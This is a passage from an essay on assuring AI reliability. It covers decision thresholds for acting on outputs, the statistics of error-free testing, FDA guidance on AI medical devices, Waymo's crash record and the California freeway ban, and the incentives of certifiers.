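They acknowledge that many philosophers reject encroachment. It has the odd consequence that a trainee watching a recording of the robot's screen could know that the laboratory was free of radiation, while the officer about to walk into it, looking at the same map, did not. But nobody has to settle this dispute to decide what to do, because the stakes clearly affect which actions are sensible, whether or not they affect belief.

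Suppose that acting on an output gains *b* if the output is right and costs *c* if it is wrong, and that doing nothing has no gain or cost. If *p* is the probability that the output is right, acting is better on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

which is the same as

p > c / (b + c)

If *b* is 1 and *c* is 9, the officer should act only if she is more than 90% sure. If *c* is 99, she needs to be more than 99% sure.

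This rule supports Schmidt and Blatt only in part. The threshold depends on the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change it. High stakes can also lower it. Suppose the map shows radiation and the police are considering clearing the street. They gain 99 if the map is right and lose 1 if it is wrong, so they should clear the street if there is more than a 1% chance that the map is right. Now suppose the map shows no radiation and an officer is considering going in without a protective suit. She gains 1 in time saved if the map is right and loses 99 if it is wrong, so she needs to be more than 99% sure that it is right. The same map could be good enough for the first decision but not the second. A certificate that calls the robot "reliable" without saying for which decisions therefore omits information its users need.

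Often there is a third option, which is to check first. If a perfect check costs *k*, checking beats acting at once whenever

k < (1 − p) × c

Suppose the officer is 99.5% sure that the room is safe. She is above the threshold, but the remaining risk still carries an expected loss of 0.005 × 99 ≈ 0.5. If a hand-held detector would settle the matter with a loss of 0.1, she should use it. The bank cases may show no more than this. The woman with a disaster to avoid should check the opening hours because checking takes little effort, whether or not she already knows them.

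The rule needs values for *b* and *c*, which people can dispute, just as they can dispute how bad each kind of error is. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. For example, a driverless car that takes the freeway may save its passenger ten minutes while putting a man repairing the road at risk.

### What a clean test can show

The officer also needs to know *p*, and this is where testing comes in. Suppose testers try a system on *n* independent cases and find no errors. If its true error rate is *e*, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − e)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on *e*, we find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

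(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives e ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean cases, testers can put the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean cases.

Combining this with the rule for acting shows how quickly the demands grow. The table assumes that a right action gains 1.

| Cost of a wrong action | How sure one must be | Clean cases needed |
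|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90% | about 30 |
| 99 | 99% | about 300 |
| 9,999 | 99.99% | about 30,000 |

These numbers are minimums. A single error among the 30,000 would raise the requirement to about 47,000. If the developers then correct the error, this changes the system slightly, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

The cases must also be ones where the system gave the output people will act on. If the breast-scan network marks one scan in 50, testers need 1.5 million scans to collect 30,000 marks. The cases must be independent and come from the conditions in which the system will be used. Thirty thousand video frames of the same corridor are worth little more than one case, and no number of tests in dry corridors would show how well the robot works in smoke.

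"With 95% confidence" means that a system with an error rate above the limit would get a clean result less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the error rate is below the limit. If twenty developers each submit a system that narrowly misses the standard, about one of them will pass by luck. A single developer can also pass this way by repeating the test until it comes out clean and not disclosing the earlier failures.

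### What the FDA asks of medical software

Few makers of medical software could collect 30,000 clean cases for every hospital and every kind of patient before selling their product. Regulators therefore ask for some evidence before the sale and more after it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its main advice on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, as a draft in January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it was still a draft this October, and that finishing it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Its recommendations are not binding, but companies that want the agency's approval have good reason to follow them.

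According to *AI as health care*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency expects developers to validate a device's performance on representative populations and to address bias early. For the breast-scan network, that would presumably mean separate results for women with dense tissue, and perhaps for women with implants.

HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's warning that performance in real use "may change or degrade over time". Manufacturers should generally have a plan for detecting and responding to such changes. How best to measure performance in use is still an open question, and Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's request for ideas from the public.

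The draft also has appendices on transparency and on evaluating usability, and an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. This is the sort of information that an expert at the robot's screen has and a novice lacks. A radiologist couldn't learn from it why the network marked a particular scan.

When a manufacturer first applies for approval of a device, it can include a plan for future updates. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application, provided that the device remains safe and effective. The plan has to include performance requirements. This seems better than either freezing the software or approving every small change separately. But strictly speaking, each change restarts the count of cases without an error, so the assurance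 depends heavily on how demanding the performance requirements are.

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, such as language models. Its discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response from the country's largest business lobby, supports this approach and notes that it has to cover devices ranging from tools that inform patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders.

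The two measures are close to the two factors Schmidt and Blatt add to the theory: the person's part in the process and the stakes. But a regulator shouldn't assume that a device is low-risk because it only gives advice, since the biased model in the *JAMA* trial did harm through advice alone.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Driverless cars have a much larger record than any medical device discussed so far. Waymo has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver up to June 2026. The cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with the company's estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% lower, or about 841 fewer injury crashes. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower.

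The human figure is adjusted upward because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%.

Waymo has an interest in the answer, but outsiders have reached a similar one. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the sort people would normally report to the police. The second figure ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

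This is excellent assurance, and nobody had to trace the cars' computations to get it. Waymo acknowledges that the evidence has limits. The company has not driven enough miles to draw statistically firm conclusions about deaths alone, and it pools results from many versions of its software. Its comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven relatively few miles on freeways. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) dates the first freeway rides for the public to November 2025.

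A year later, on 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that on 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In another incident that month, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. It suspended freeway driving in its other cities too, but kept driving on surface streets everywhere.

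The record and the ban are compatible because they concern different driving conditions. A low crash rate on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will behave at a closed freeway lane with people working in it. The absence of injuries at such closures is also weak evidence. If Waymo's cars had met 300 of them without hurting anyone, the injury rate could still be as high as one in 100, by the 3/n rule. The department had evidence of cars repeatedly driving into places where workers were standing, which is more informative than a count of injuries.

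The ban may itself cause injuries if people who would have ridden in a Waymo now drive themselves, but Waymo's analysis has no freeway comparison that would show how large this effect is. The order also stops the cars only where the company lacks good evidence, and leaves them running on the streets where its evidence is good. The regulator might have left the cars on the freeway if it had looked only at the overall injury rate, or banned the service altogether if it had reacted to the incidents without considering the record.

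To return, Waymo must give the department sufficient evidence that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The department is asking for assurance about the conditions in which the cars failed, but Waymo's engineers also need to know why they failed. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in several cities in May to improve how the cars handled construction zones, and the department said the latest incursion happened despite earlier corrective actions. Unless the engineers find out why the cars still drove in, their next correction may be no better than the last.

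California tightened its rules for driverless cars in April 2026. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since 2018. Companies must now meet stricter permit criteria and report more data. Sierra Daily News reports that local emergency officials can also declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter. This precaution is useful because it doesn't depend on the cars detecting an emergency themselves.

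### Who needs assurance and who needs explanation

Schmidt and Blatt distinguish developers, certifiers, users and the public, and also discuss the people a system affects. These groups need different things:

| | Assurance | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Test results for each version and each condition of use | Of failures, in order to repair them |
| Certifier | Independent tests, with typical users | Of the design, and of serious failures |
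| User | A certificate for her use, and a list of known limits | Only where it helps her notice wrong outputs |
| Affected person | Evidence that someone competent has checked | Of decisions that others impose on her |

Certifiers' needs are the hardest to determine. Schmidt and Blatt think they need a "construction model" of the system, which lists its main parts and how they work together, the important design choices, the problems that developers expect in particular uses, and what they have done about them. This model doesn't explain any output, and a developer can supply it for a network that nobody fully understands. But it requires some openness about what is inside, and Schmidt and Blatt concede to Alvarado that computational reliabilism can't avoid transparency completely. A certifier who knew that the robot's map was built for solid sources would know to test it on a spill.

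A certifier with a fixed budget has to choose between paying for more test cases, which provide evidence from outside the system, and paying for more time with the engineers, who can explain its inner workings. The 3/n rule can help decide how to divide the money. The first 300 error-free test cases lower the upper limit on the error rate to 1%, but another 300 only lower it to 0.5%. After a few thousand ordinary cases, it is probably better to spend the next month finding out what might go wrong and testing for it.

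Users mostly need assurance, because few of them could use an explanation in the time they have. Schmidt and Blatt are more cautious, and suspect that in many sensitive uses a system may be unacceptable without explanations, however reliable it is. That seems right when the user has to justify a decision to someone else, as a loan officer does, but less so for the officer with the radiation map, who would gain more from a second detector than from an explanation.

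The people affected by a system are the most varied group. A Waymo passenger has chosen to ride in the car, but a road worker hasn't chosen to be near it and can't read a model card before it arrives. He needs someone to make sure in advance that the cars will stay out of his work zone. An explanation afterwards wouldn't have protected him, though he might fairly expect the company to account for what happened. Someone refused a loan has a stronger claim to reasons, and European law gives her a right to them.

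### Who checks the certifier

If most people have to rely on certifiers, they need grounds for thinking the certifiers are any good, and this adds another check to Durán and Formanek's chain.

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients had no reason to suspect her, because Britain's General Medical Council had registered her in the 1990s. A local newspaper reporter exposed her, and the Council has admitted that its checks on her were inadequate when it registered her.

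Schmidt and Blatt would find the last detail encouraging. They argue that certifiers should work to recognised standards, under constant scrutiny from experts and the public. They think people will usually be justified in trusting certifiers in liberal democracies, because free speech there allows others to reveal misconduct. This is sensible but incomplete, since Alemi worked in a liberal democracy and scrutiny still took two decades to reach her.

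Who pays the certifier also matters. Suppose developers submit 100 systems, of which 80 are good, and the certifier passes 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad. Of the 78 certificates it issues, 76 (97%) are deserved. If it starts passing half of the bad systems, the figure falls to 88%. Developers with bad systems may then come to prefer this certifier. Once half of the systems it receives are bad, only about two-thirds of its certificates are deserved, although they look the same as before. A certifier that depends on developers' fees has some reason to let this happen. Insurers have the opposite incentive, since they lose money if they underestimate how often a car will crash.

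The chain doesn't have to go on forever, because other people can check a certifier's predictions without having to trust a further authority. Systems that the certifier has called safe should rarely have accidents. An auditor can also retest a random sample of certified systems. If all 30 systems in a sample pass, the share of undeserved certificates is probably below 10%, by the same rule the certifier uses on the systems.

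Assurance requires data, and for driverless cars the American data are poor. *Rise of the machines*, a study by IIHS researchers, found that companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but the others don't, so nobody outside those companies can work out their crash rates. Even for Waymo, the researchers had to read the crash reports and judge which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. Across all companies, there were 736 crashes on public roads with the automation on, and the researchers judged that only 22% met that standard. The study's abstract calls this method unsustainable as the number of cars grows.
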